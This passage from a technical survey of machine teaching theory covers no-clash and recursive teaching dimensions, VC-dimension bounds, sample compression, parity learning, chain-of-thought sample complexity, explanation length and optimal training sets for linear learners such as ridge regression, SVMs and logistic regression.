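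The *no-clash teaching dimension* (NCTD) is the smallest worst-case number of examples per concept for which such an assignment exists. By this theorem, no teaching method that obeys the rule can guarantee a smaller number.

The smallest interesting class contains all four concepts on two cases, a and b. Here 01 denotes the concept that labels a "no" and b "yes". A version-space learner needs both labels to identify any of the concepts. An agreed order does not help, because every concept is equally hard to teach, so the RTD is also 2. But the following assignment uses one example per concept.

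| Concept | Example shown | Other concept that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | a is a no | 01 |
| 01 | b is a yes | 11 |
| 11 | a is a yes | 10 |
| 10 | b is a no | 00 |

The example for 01 rules out 00, the example for 11 rules out 01, the example for 10 rules out 11, and the example for 00 rules out 10. That covers four of the six pairs. In the other two, 00 with 11 and 01 with 10, each concept's example rules out the other concept. No pair clashes, so the NCTD is 1.

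This learner picks 00 over 01, 01 over 11, 11 over 10, and 10 over 00. These preferences form a cycle, so no agreed order can produce them.

The same trick works on the six rules for the numbers 1 to 6 (even, prime, at least 4, multiple of 3, square, divides 6). A version-space learner needs two examples to learn each rule, but one is enough if the teacher conveys "is even" by "3 is a no", "is prime" by "6 is a no", "is at least 4" by "5 is a yes", "is a multiple of 3" by "3 is a yes", "is a square" by "1 is a yes", and "divides 6" by "2 is a yes". Here too, some preferences are circular, because the learner picks "is prime" over "is a square", "is a square" over "divides 6", and "divides 6" over "is prime".

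These conventions look much like codes, since nothing about the number 3 suggests that "3 is a no" should mean "is even" rather than "is a square". The Goldman–Mathias rule allows arbitrary conventions as long as more evidence never overturns their result. It is best seen as a minimum standard. A teacher and learner who break it are using examples as something other than evidence, but they can follow it and still rely on an agreement that no outsider could guess.

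For the class of all functions on m cases, pairing up the cases and using the two-case trick on each pair gives an NCTD of at most m/2, rounded up. Kirkpatrick and colleagues showed that this is also the minimum. If two concepts differ on only one case, that case has to appear in the examples for at least one of them, or they would clash. Each of the 2ᵐ concepts has m such neighbours, which makes m · 2ᵐ/2 pairs, so the average concept needs at least m/2 examples. A learner that considers every function on a million cases possible therefore still needs half a million examples, even under the best convention that avoids clashes.

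The next table extends the earlier comparison of classes on 1,048,576 cases.

| Class | TD | RTD | NCTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| At most one yes | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1 |
| Parities | 20 | 20 | at most 10 |
| Conjunctions | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Boxes | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All functions | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 524,288 |

The figure for parities comes from the 20 strings that contain a single 1. Parity rules can label those strings in every possible way, so pairing the strings up works as before. Conjunctions and boxes need more than one example, because the classes contain billions of concepts and there are only about two million labelled examples. In general, no two concepts can share a set of examples, so the counting limit still applies.

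Finding the best convention can be hard. For any fixed k, a fairly simple procedure can check whether the RTD of an explicitly listed class is at most k and produce the order. But Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that even deciding whether the NCTD is 1 is NP-hard.

### Bounds in terms of the VC dimension

The teaching dimension of a class can be much larger or much smaller than its VC dimension. The number of examples needed for teaching is more closely tied to the VC dimension when the teacher and learner agree in advance on an order of the concepts. For finite classes, a low VC dimension implies a low recursive teaching dimension (RTD), which measures teaching with such an order, but the tightest bound is not known.

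For any class, the RTD is at most log₂|C|, because that bound on the easiest concept still holds as concepts are removed. The bound that Moran and colleagues proved for the easiest concept in 2015 carries over in the same way. For a class of VC dimension d, it is

d · 2^(d+3) · (log(4e²) + log log |C|).

In 2016 Chen, Cheng and Tang removed the dependence on |C| and obtained a bound of the order of d · 2ᵈ. A year later, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes*, proved that

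RTD(C) ≤ 39.3752d² − 3.6330d.

The proof counts patterns, the different ways the class can label a given set of cases. A class of VC dimension d has at most about 1.72ˣ patterns on any x cases once x reaches roughly 4.72d, far fewer than the 2ˣ conceivable ones. The teacher chooses a group of cases, with size proportional to x, and fixes their labels, making both choices so that as few concepts as possible, but at least one, remain.

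The remaining concepts then show at most 1.72ˣ⁻¹ patterns on any x − 1 cases. If they showed more on some set of that size, the teacher could swap part of the group for that set and leave even fewer concepts, which contradicts the choice. Repeating the step for ever smaller x eventually leaves one concept. The total number of examples is on the order of x + (x − 1) + … + 1, and therefore of d². Removing concepts never raises the VC dimension, so the same bound applies in every round of recursive teaching.

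For d = 10, the bound is 3,901 examples. The simple bound log₂|C| is lower unless the domain has more than about 2³⁹⁰ cases, because a class with a VC dimension of 10 cannot be very large on a smaller domain. The theorem therefore does not help in practice when the domain has a million cases. It starts to help with domains such as texts or images, which easily exceed 2³⁹⁰ cases.

It is an open question whether the RTD is at most a constant times d. The method of Hu and colleagues could prove such a bound only if each step used a fixed number of examples instead of a number proportional to x, and they saw this requirement as the main obstacle. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, by Cai, Gupta and colleagues, still cited the quadratic bound in November 2026. Even for d = 2, the largest possible RTD is known only to be somewhere from 3 to 6.

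Many familiar classes have a tighter bound than the general one. Doliwa and colleagues proved that the RTD is at most the VC dimension whenever the intersection of any two concepts in the class is also in the class, as with boxes if the empty box is included. They proved the same for classes that are as large as their VC dimension allows. Hu and colleagues add that the RTD of a large class drawn at random is almost certainly below its VC dimension, so a class in which it is higher must have a rather special structure.

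### A small class that breaks the simplest bound

The RTD can exceed the VC dimension, as it does for a class of ten concepts found by Manfred Warmuth. The class is defined on five cases arranged in a ring. Each concept consists of two neighbouring cases, with or without the case opposite them.

| Neighbouring pair | Only the pair | The pair and the opposite case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 11000 | 11010 |
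| 2 and 3 | 01100 | 01101 |
| 3 and 4 | 00110 | 10110 |
| 4 and 5 | 00011 | 01011 |
| 5 and 1 | 10001 | 10101 |

The VC dimension is 2, because any two cases can have all four combinations of labels but no three can have all eight. Any three cases in a ring of five are either three in a row or a neighbouring pair and the case opposite it. Three in a row are never all labelled yes, and a pair and its opposite are never all labelled no. The second holds because every concept labels at least two neighbours yes, and the two cases left over are not neighbours.

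The RTD, however, is 3. For cases 1 and 2, two concepts have the labels yes and yes, three have yes and no, three have no and yes, and two have no and no. The other nine pairs of cases give the same counts. Two examples therefore never single out a concept, so the first concept in any order needs at least three. Three are always enough, because the labels of a concept's neighbouring pair and of the case opposite single it out.

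Doliwa and colleagues confirmed these figures by computer and proved that Warmuth's class is the smallest possible example, since any class whose RTD exceeds its VC dimension has at least ten concepts and at least five cases. By combining n copies of Warmuth's class, they obtained classes with a VC dimension of 2n and an RTD of 3n, so the gap can be arbitrarily large. Chen, Cheng and Tang later used programs that search for solutions to large sets of logical constraints to find classes with a ratio of RTD to VC dimension of 5 to 3. A proof that the RTD is not linear in d would need a family of classes in which this ratio grows without limit, and no such family is known.

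Circular preferences remove the excess in Warmuth's class. The teacher conveys a pair without its opposite by showing both cases of the pair, and a pair with its opposite by showing the opposite case and whichever case of the pair comes first going round the ring. All the examples are positive and no two concepts clash, so two examples are enough. Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that one example is too few, so the NCTD is 2, the same as the VC dimension. They found no class in which the NCTD is higher than the VC dimension, and asked whether one exists.

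*The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, by Liu and Li, offers a proof that the no-clash teaching dimension of a finite class never exceeds its VC dimension, but the proof has a gap. It uses a procedure that starts with a finite class of VC dimension d and considers every labelled set of d examples. Whenever a set fits exactly one concept, the procedure assigns the set to that concept. It then removes the concepts that have received a set and repeats with the rest. The argument relies on a lemma that in every round at least one set fits exactly one remaining concept.

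This procedure is recursive teaching with at most d examples per concept. If it always removed every concept, the RTD would never exceed the VC dimension, but Warmuth's class is a counterexample. Each of the 40 labelled pairs in that class fits two or three concepts, so the procedure stops in the first round without removing any. The paper illustrates its method on a class with only four cases, where this problem cannot arise, because a class needs at least five cases for its RTD to exceed its VC dimension.

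The inequality may still hold even though the proof fails, and Warmuth's class satisfies it. In *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs*, Khazaliya and Kuske (2026) still described the general question as open that October, but they settled it for one family of classes. In this family, the cases are the points of a network that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, and each concept consists of one point and all the points joined to it. They proved that two examples per concept are always enough, improving on the best earlier bound of five. They also showed that any class of at most five concepts has an NCTD of at most 1. For classes in general, the best bound in terms of d is still the quadratic one for the RTD, which also applies to the NCTD because the NCTD is never larger than the RTD.

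### Compressing a sample

A related problem is to shorten a list of examples that someone else has chosen. A *sample compression scheme* consists of a compressor and a reconstructor. The compressor receives a sample, a finite list of labelled examples that fits some concept in the class. It keeps a few of these examples and may add a short string of bits. The reconstructor receives only this output and must produce a rule that correctly labels every example in the original sample. For rectangles, the compressor can keep at most four examples labelled yes, those furthest to the left, right, top and bottom. The reconstructor draws the smallest rectangle around them, which contains all the other examples labelled yes and none of those labelled no.

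Nick Littlestone and Warmuth asked in 1986 whether every class of VC dimension d has a scheme whose size depends only on d. Thirty years later, Moran and Yehudayoff proved that it does, but their bound was exponential in d. Cai and colleagues have now proved, with an argument that an AI system found and they simplified, that every class of VC dimension d has a scheme that keeps

O(d² log² d) examples and O(d log² d) extra bits,

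however long the sample is. They describe this as the first polynomial bound for all classes. (Mansouri and Zilles had already announced a quadratic scheme in the title of their 2022 paper, but Cai and colleagues treat the question as open until their own proof.) Some classes need at least d examples, and whether a constant times d is always enough remains open.

In this scheme, the reconstructed rule is a weighted vote among concepts in the class. Sending a list of voters would take too much space, so the compressor and reconstructor agree beforehand on any order of all the concepts. The compressor then keeps a set W of cases from the sample. Concepts that label every case in W the same way form a group, and the first concept of each group in the agreed order is a voter. The reconstructor can work out the voters from W without knowing any labels. Because the class has VC dimension d, there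 are at most (|W| + 1)ᵈ voters, far fewer than 2 to the power |W|.

Suppose that some weighting of the representatives puts at most a quarter of the weight on the wrong label at each case in the sample. The compressor can then find a weighted vote that is right on the whole sample. It starts with equal weights. In each of O(d log d) rounds, it picks the sample case on which the current weights do worst and lowers the weight of every representative that gets that case wrong. When averaged over the rounds, the weights put more than half of their total on the correct label at every case in the sample. The compressor keeps the labelled cases it used, with bits that record their order, so that the reconstructor can repeat the calculation.

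The hard part is finding a small W for which such a weighting exists. The compressor starts with W empty, so all concepts form one group, and puts all the weight on a concept that fits the sample. That weighting makes no errors, but the concept may come too late in the order to be a representative. In each round, the compressor moves weight towards earlier concepts within each group, as far as it can while keeping errors at each sample case within a small allowance. To choose the new weighting, Cai and colleagues use a game in which two players each propose one. A group is chosen at random, a concept is drawn from each player's weighting within that group, and the player with the earlier concept wins. They pick a weighting that no permitted rival beats more than half the time.

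If this weighting still puts weight on later concepts, the limit on errors must be the only reason. The earlier concepts must therefore disagree with the later ones on some cases in the sample, and adding a few of those cases to W separates the two groups.

Sometimes at least half of the total weight lies in groups where a single concept holds more than half of the group's weight. A final batch of cases then separates each such concept from all the earlier ones in its group, which makes it a representative. The representatives hold at least a quarter of the total weight. The errors in the whole weighting are at most 1/16 at every case, so among the representatives alone they are at most (1/16)/(1/4) = 1/4, as required.

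Otherwise the weight within groups is spread out, and O(d log d) new cases split the groups noticeably. The proof measures the splitting by entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify the group of a concept drawn with probability proportional to its weight. Each round raises the entropy by more than 1/128 of a bit. But the entropy cannot exceed d log₂(|W| + 1), which grows only slowly as W grows, so the process ends within O(d log d) rounds. Each round adds O(d log d) cases, so W has O(d² log² d) cases in total, including the final batch.

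The theorem describes how the scheme's size grows with d but does not provide a usable scheme. For d = 1, the constants in the proof give an upper bound of more than two billion examples, although simple schemes for thresholds keep only one.

Compressing a sample can be easier than teaching a concept, but it is harder in that the compressor can choose examples only from the sample. In the class where each of 2²⁰ concepts has its own identifying case, a teacher needs one example. However, a sample may contain only the 20 extra cases, which the class can label in every possible way. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite a result of Floyd and Warmuth which implies that any compression scheme for this class that stores no extra bits must sometimes keep at least five examples.

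Compression is easier than teaching because the reconstructed rule has to be right only on the sample. A compression scheme may also use codes that the Goldman–Mathias rule forbids. For the class of all functions on five cases, some schemes keep at most two examples, whereas the NCTD is 3. Teaching with such a scheme would therefore break the Goldman–Mathias rule, and the learner would sometimes change its hypothesis after seeing another true example.

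The reconstructed rule need not belong to the class. In the scheme of Cai and colleagues, it is a weighted vote among as many as (k + 1)ᵈ concepts, where k is the number of examples kept, and the theorem does not limit the time needed to find those concepts. A learner that can represent only single concepts from the class may be unable to represent the vote, and one with little computing power may be unable to compute it.

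## Whether the weaker learner can represent and compute the concept

If the learner's class does not contain the concept, no choice of labelled examples will make the learner right on every case. The smallest example is *exclusive-or*, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if exactly one of them is 1. Suppose the learner is linear, so that each of its concepts has the form

yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b ≥ 0

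for some numbers w₁, w₂ and b. To answer yes on (1,0) and (0,1), it needs w₁ + b ≥ 0 and w₂ + b ≥ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0. To answer no on (0,0) and (1,1), it needs b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. Both can't be true, so every linear rule gets at least one of the four cases wrong.

Three out of four is possible. "At least one input is 1" is a linear rule, and it fails only on (1,1). If the four cases are equally common, the learner will mislabel a quarter of them however many examples it sees. This is its *error floor*, the smallest share of cases that any concept h in its class C gets wrong:

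floor = min over h in C of P(h(x) ≠ c(x)), where c is the target.

The lowest error a linear rule can reach on exclusive-or depends on how often each of the four input pairs occurs. For each pair, some linear rule is wrong only on that pair, so the lowest error is the probability of the rarest pair. For example, if the two inputs are never both 1, the rule "at least one input is 1" makes no errors. With more inputs, the lowest error can be much higher. Exclusive-or is parity on two bits, and for parity on 20 bits the best linear rule is right on only 58.8% of strings, little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

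### Labels and features

The floor disappears if the learner gets a third input, the product x₁·x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | Exclusive-or | x₁·x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 |

The last column is a weighted sum of the three inputs x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂, and it is 1 exactly when the exclusive-or of x₁ and x₂ is true. The rule "yes if x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ ≥ 1/2" is therefore linear in these inputs and correct in all four cases.

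Labelled examples select a concept from the learner's class, while a new feature enlarges the class. Without the product, the linear learner can represent 14 of the 16 concepts on the four cases, all except exclusive-or and its opposite. With the product, it can represent all 16, but the examples then have more concepts to rule out. Without the product, three examples are enough to teach "at least one input is 1", because the only other concept that fits the labels of (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1) is exclusive-or, which the learner cannot represent. With the product, the learner can represent exclusive-or, so it needs a fourth example, (1,1), to rule it out.

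The number of random examples required rises quickly if the teacher doesn't know which feature the learner needs. A linear learner with 100 inputs has a VC dimension of 101. Including the products of all pairs adds 4,950 features and raises the VC dimension to 5,051, so the learner may need about fifty times as many examples. A teacher who can name the one product that matters avoids nearly all of this increase.

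A definition such as "multiply the two inputs" conveys a feature only if the learner can compute it. Otherwise the teacher has to supply the feature's value for every new case. For example, a beginner at chess who can't evaluate positions could still choose good moves by comparing an engine's scores for them, but would stop choosing well without the scores.

Research on "teaching representations" deals with how to convey a particular description of a concept, not with whether the learner can represent or compute it. *When Redundancy Matters* (Ferri, Garigliotti and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that one concept can have many descriptions. For example, "powers of 2" and "numbers of subsets of a finite set" describe the same numbers. If the learner always picks the simplest description that fits, a teacher who wants to convey the other one, and does not realise that the two are equivalent,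 will look for an example that separates them and never find it.

Their alternative, Greedy, goes through the possible sets of examples from smallest to largest and assigns each to the simplest description that fits it and does not have a set yet. They tried this on 2,952 logical formulas with three variables, which express 246 different concepts. With sets of at most five examples, the ordinary method conveyed 170 concepts, while Greedy conveyed 2,895 of the formulas, covering all 246 concepts. But when they also counted formulas that differ only in the order of their conditions, there were 79,158 formulas and only 3,488 sets of examples. Greedy used up all the sets and conveyed only 189 concepts.

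Greedy depends on a code. Two descriptions of the same concept always clash, because each fits the other's examples, so no method that obeys the Goldman–Mathias rule can teach both. The learner also doesn't acquire a new feature, since it shares a language with the teacher and could already write every formula it is taught. But the description it learns can matter a good deal, because one may be much faster to apply than another.

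### Concepts that the learner can represent but not find

A learner may be able to represent a concept and still have no practical way of finding it. The standard example is *sparse parity*, a parity rule in which only k of the n positions count. With random examples, simple algebra is enough to find the positions. Take three bits, and write a, b and c for whether each position counts (1 if it does). Suppose the learner sees that 110 is a yes, 011 is a yes and 111 is a no. These labels give three equations, in which only odd and even matter:

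a + b = 1, b + c = 1, a + b + c = 0.

Substituting the first equation into the third gives c = 1. The second equation then gives b = 0, and the first gives a = 1, so the first and third positions count. For 100 bits, 110 random examples determine the answer with a probability of over 99.9%, and solving the equations takes on the order of a million elementary steps.

Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, does badly on parity. It makes many small changes to the network's weights, each in the direction that most reduces the average error. If we write yes and no as +1 and −1 and measure error by squared differences, the only part of each change that depends on the target rule is the average, over all inputs, of the correct answer times the sensitivity of the network's output to that weight. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are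 perpendicular as vectors. The squares of these averages, summed over all possible targets, therefore add up to at most the average squared sensitivity, however many targets there are.

All the candidate targets therefore share a fixed amount of signal. If the target depends on 3 of 100 positions, there are 161,700 candidates, and training is slow but feasible. If it depends on 50, there are about 10²⁹ candidates, and the typical signal is around 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the sensitivity, too weak to guide training at ordinary numerical precision. More examples do not help, because this signal is already an average over every possible string.

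*Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) gives a formal version, based on earlier work by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. If a random half of the d positions matter and all strings are equally likely, then with high probability the network's error stays close to 1/2 unless the number of updates is exponential in d.

This result covers only full gradient descent, which averages over all the inputs at every update. Abbe and Sandon showed that updates based on individual examples can learn parities efficiently from specially constructed starting weights, though nobody trains ordinary networks that way. The result for full gradient descent also assumes that all strings are equally likely. In strings with very few 1s, each position that counts has a visible effect on the label, so a teacher who knows how the learner works can make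 the problem easier by choosing such strings. The algebraic method needs correct labels. If one label in ten is wrong, the chance that 1,000 equations are all correct is below 10⁻⁴⁵, and no fast method is known for solving large problems of this kind.

Gradient descent can take a long time to learn a linear concept, even when the learner can represent the concept and has enough examples to determine it. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, study the rule that leaves the widest possible margin between the yes and no examples. They prove that, for any linear concept on d bits, some set of at most 2d + 2 examples makes this rule match the concept exactly. Gradient descent with the usual measure of error converges to the same rule. But when they simulated it on whether one binary number is at least as large as another, using a small training set known to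 be sufficient, it took so long that they plotted the time on an exponential scale.

Training can also degrade a correct solution. György and colleagues cite an experiment by Van den Broeck, who set the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that it solved a logic task exactly. Training the network on examples of that task could then make it worse.

### Showing the steps

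A teacher can make parity much easier by showing intermediate results. Wies and colleagues pair up the positions that count, label the parity of each pair, then pair up those results, and so on until one result remains. For four positions, the steps are

p₁ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, p₂ = x₃ ⊕ x₄, answer = p₁ ⊕ p₂,

where ⊕ stands for exclusive-or. In a 32-bit problem, 16 positions count. A learner that sees only the answer has to pick out one of 601,080,390 possible sets of positions. If it also sees the steps, it has 15 small problems to solve, and for each one it only has to find which two earlier bits were combined. Even at the last step there are only 1,035 pairs to choose from.

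Wies and colleagues prove that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one symbol at a time, can learn parity this way with a number of examples and updates polynomial in d. During training, the network is given the correct results of earlier steps, but afterwards it uses its own. This reduces accuracy only slightly, because the final answer can be wrong only if at least one step goes wrong. If each of the 15 steps has an error rate of 0.1%, the answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

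They also trained transformers on problems with 8 to 256 bits. A transformer trained with intermediate labels learned the 32-bit problem easily, while one trained without them had learned nothing about it after more than two million updates.

The method extends well beyond parity. Any yes-or-no question that a computer can answer in polynomial time breaks down into a polynomial number of simple logical operations, and Wies and colleagues prove that a network can learn to answer the question from labels for all of these operations. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some such questions that no polynomial-time learner can learn to answer if it sees only the final answers.

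Teaching in steps can also remove an error floor. The feature that the linear learner needed for exclusive-or, x₁·x₂, is itself a linear concept, "both inputs are 1", which a teacher can convey with three labelled examples. If the learner can then use its own answer as a third input, four more examples teach it exclusive-or. Labels can therefore convey a new feature if the learner can represent it and can build on its own results. Without these smaller steps, splitting a long parity into pairs would not help a linear learner, because each step would still be an exclusive-or.

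### How much the steps save

Language models often write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, model this with a fixed rule that reads a string of bits and adds one more bit to the end. After T repetitions, the last bit is the answer. The learner knows a class of possible rules, with VC dimension d, and has to predict the answers. Leaving out constants and the dependence on the tolerated error, they prove that

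- with only the answers visible, about d·T random examples are enough, and some classes need that many;
- with the whole chain visible, about d·log T are enough.

For d = 10 and T = 1,000, dT is 10,000, the scale of the bound when the chain is hidden, while d log₂ T is about 100, the scale when it is visible. When the chain is visible, m chains give mT labelled examples of the one-step rule. A class of VC dimension d can label mT cases in at most (emT/d)ᵈ ways, and the bound depends on the logarithm of this count, so it grows only logarithmically with T. When the chain is hidden, the learner does not know which strings the rule was applied to. There can be up to 2ᵀ of them for each input, and the logarithm of 2ᵀ is proportional to T, so the bound grows linearly with T.

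*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) shows that, with visible steps, the number of examples need not grow with the length of the chain, even logarithmically, although the bound can be exponential in the VC dimension. These results measure error only in the final answer. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) counts a single wrong symbol anywhere in the chain as a failure.

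*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) drops the assumption that examples are random. An adversary asks the questions one by one, the learner answers each before seeing the correct answer, and the learner is judged by its total number of mistakes. The *Littlestone dimension* L of a class is the number of mistakes that the best learner makes in the worst case. For a class of a million thresholds, L is 19, because a learner that always gives the answer most of the remaining candidates give rules out at least half of them with each mistake.

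With visible steps, the learner makes at most L mistakes, however long the chain is. It keeps every rule that fits the chains seen so far. For each new question, it groups these rules by the chain they would produce and predicts the chain of the group with the largest Littlestone dimension. At most one group can have the same dimension as all the remaining rules together, because two such groups would let an adversary force one more mistake than that dimension allows. Every wrong prediction therefore lowers the dimension by at least 1, and since the dimension starts at L, this can happen at most L times. With hidden steps, the number of mistakes can grow with the length of the chain, but no faster than its logarithm.

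In this worst-case setting, seeing the steps may not reduce the number of mistakes at all. Doron-Arad and colleagues studied a linear rule that reads the last d bits, and found that the best learner makes on the order of d² mistakes whether or not it sees the steps. Seeing them does reduce computation, because the learner can then find suitable weights quickly by linear programming. Joshi and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these rules when the steps are hidden, however it represents what it has learned. Their proof assumes that certain shallow circuits are hard to learn, which would follow, for instance, if inverting RSA encryption is hard.

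These comparisons also assume that the rule is deterministic, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. Doron-Arad and colleagues constructed a pair of random rules that are easy to tell apart one step at a time. But if only the last of M steps is visible, any learner makes on average on the order of 2ᴹ more mistakes over about 4ᴹ questions than if it had known the rule.

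A chain of steps helps only if the steps come from a rule in the learner's class. Even then, the learner has to carry out every step. A person may understand each line of a calculation but be unable to complete a million lines.

### How short an explanation can be

People who cannot work through all the steps may want a shorter explanation. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves a limit on how short an explanation can be while still matching the model on every input. Let K(f) be the length of the shortest program for a model f, and let an explanation g be a simpler function that stands in for the model. If K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a fixed constant, then g must differ from f on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, the program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

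The theorem guarantees only that a shorter explanation will be wrong on at least one input. Suppose a model answers "no" on all of a million cases except case 370,211. The explanation "never" is about 20 bits shorter than an exact one and wrong only on that case, so it would be excellent for most purposes.

The limit is more serious for concepts with no pattern. Rao considers functions that assign a random yes-or-no label to each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits. For almost all of these functions, Rao's proof shows that any program up to about 18% of the length of the full table of labels is wrong on at least a quarter of the strings. Rao claims the same for programs only slightly shorter than the table, but this is false. A program could store three quarters of the table and answer no for the rest, which would make it wrong on only about an eighth of the strings. Standard results on lossy compression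 give the full trade-off: a program needs about 53% of the table's length to get the error down to 10%, and about 92% to get it down to 1%.

A model that does well on new cases has found some pattern in them, so it is not much like a random table and may even have a very short description. In principle, AlphaZero can be reproduced from its training code and the seed for its random numbers. That description is short and exact, but a chess player can learn nothing from it, because reproducing AlphaZero from it takes an enormous amount of computation. Joshi and colleagues point out more generally that many functions have short programs that take very long to run. Rao uses program length to measure the mental effort needed to understand a function, but program length leaves out running time, which may be the larger part of the effort. A longer explanation with the steps written out can be easier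 to follow than a short one.

An explanation can also be shorter than the model and never wrong on the inputs that occur. Rao claims that a simpler explanation must have some average error as well, but this fails if some inputs in the domain never occur. For example, "at least one input is 1" correctly describes exclusive-or if the inputs are never both 1.

A related idea is to explain the model only near one input. Rao argues that for smooth functions this takes very few bits, growing only with the logarithm of the size of the neighbourhood. That is right when the neighbourhood is so small that the model's output hardly changes within it, because a single number is then enough to describe the output. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao divides the space into small regions and gives each its own value, but does not count the bits needed to store those values. Ten inputs with ten divisions each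 would require 10¹⁰ values.

Rao also concludes that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible error. The theorem about differing on one input cannot establish this, because it rules out zero error but not negligible error.

A simple approximation can be more useful to a weaker learner than the exact concept. Telle and colleagues count the errors a learner makes when applying a concept. Suppose a learner misapplies the exact rule in 20% of cases but applies a simpler rule without error, and the two rules disagree in 5% of cases. The learner will be right 95% of the time with the simpler rule and 80% of the time with the exact one.

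Whether an approximation is good enough depends on how the inputs are chosen. An error on one input in a million will rarely matter if inputs arrive at random, but someone who knows which input it is can trigger the error every time.

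## Choosing examples for a particular, imperfect learner

A version-space learner keeps every concept that fits its examples. Most real learning programs choose just one, and a teacher who knows the algorithm they use can exploit this. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2016) illustrates the difference with thresholds on the real numbers. As with thresholds on the rational numbers, no finite set of examples teaches a version-space learner the threshold 5. But a *support vector machine* (SVM), a standard program for separating yeses from noes, puts the boundary halfway between the nearest yes and no. The examples "4 is a no" and "6 is a yes" therefore teach it the threshold 5 exactly.

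### Teaching as an optimization problem

*Machine teaching* means designing the best training set for a known learner and a known target. Zhu and colleagues write it as one optimization problem inside another. The teacher looks for the training set D that minimizes

risk(θ) + α · cost(D), where θ is what the learner learns from D.

The risk measures how far θ is from the target, the cost is usually the number of examples, and α sets how much the cost matters. The learner solves the inner problem, typically by choosing the θ that minimizes its errors on D plus a penalty for complicated answers. The teaching dimension is the special case in which the learner is a version-space learner and the risk is zero if only the target remains and infinite otherwise.

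This formulation also covers attacks. An attacker who sends emails chosen to shift a spam filter's threshold is teaching the filter a target that its owner does not want.

Like the search for ordinary teaching sets, this problem is NP-hard even in simple versions. For some learners, though, there is an exact formula.

### Linear learners

*Ridge regression* predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs, w·x. Given an input x with the label y, it chooses the weights w that minimize

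½(w·x − y)² + (λ/2)‖w‖².

With several examples, it sums the first term over all of them. The second term penalizes large weights, which keeps the learner from fitting noise too closely, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose λ is 1 and the target weights are (3,4). The true label of the input (3,4) is 3·3 + 4·4 = 25. If the teacher shows only that example, the penalty pulls the learner's weights down to about (2.88, 3.85). If the teacher labels the same input 26, the learner arrives at exactly (3,4). To check this, note that at the minimum the derivative (w·x − y)x + λw must be zero, and at w = (3,4) it is

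(25 − 26)·(3,4) + 1·(3,4) = (0,0).

The expression has a single lowest point, so no other weights minimize it. Liu and Zhu proved that one example is enough for any nonzero target, however many weights there are.

This is possible because the example encodes the target weights. After a single example, the learner's weights are always a multiple of the input, so the input sets their direction and the label sets their size. To teach a million weights, the teacher would need an input with a million numbers. The counting limit does not apply to real-valued examples like this one.

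The label 26 is false. A teacher who gives only true labels cannot teach this learner the exact target weights, because an example with a true label has no error at those weights and so cannot offset the penalty there. The teacher can still get very close by using large inputs. For example, the input (30,40) with its true label, 250, produces weights of about (2.999, 3.998).

The false label breaks the Goldman–Mathias rule against collusion. Liu and Zhu add that further true examples would generally change the learner's answer, which would break the other half of the rule, but this is wrong for the learner they define. A true example has no error at (3,4), so adding one does not move the learner. Their claim would hold for a learner that averages its errors instead of adding them up, because each true example would then reduce the influence of the false one.

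SVMs and *logistic regression*, which estimates the probability of a yes, also use weighted sums and a penalty, but their labels can only be yes or no (+1 or −1). This limits how hard one example can pull. At the minimum, the pull of the examples on the weights has to balance the penalty. Liu and Zhu's lower bound comes down to multiplying both sides of this balance by w, which gives

λ‖w‖² = sum of the examples' contributions.

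For an SVM, an example contributes at most 1, because examples well on the correct side of the boundary contribute nothing. For logistic regression, an example contributes t/(1 + eᵗ), where t = y(w·x), which is never more than about 0.2785. With λ = 1 and weights (3,4), the left side is 25, so an SVM needs at least 25 examples and logistic regression at least 90. These numbers are also enough. For the SVM, the teacher can show the input (0.12, 0.16), labeled yes, 25 times. In ridge regression, the label can be any number, so one example can contribute as much as needed.

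The table shows the number of examples for this target. An offset is a constant that the learner adds to the weighted sum and does not penalize.

| Learner | Exact weights | Exact weights and offset | Correct yes-or-no labels | Correct labels, with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 1 | 2 | – | – |
| SVM | 25 | 25 or 26 | 1 | 2 |
| Logistic regression | 90 | 90 | 1 | 2 |

The last two columns are much lower because doubling or halving all the weights leaves every yes-or-no label unchanged. The teacher can therefore aim for very small weights, which incur almost no penalty. For a teacher who wants to convey a concept, these are the relevant columns. Two examples are enough however many inputs there are, although the VC dimension grows with the number of inputs. (György and colleagues allowed up to 2d + 2 examples for a similar learner, but their inputs were strings of bits,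 so the teacher could not place a point wherever it was needed.)

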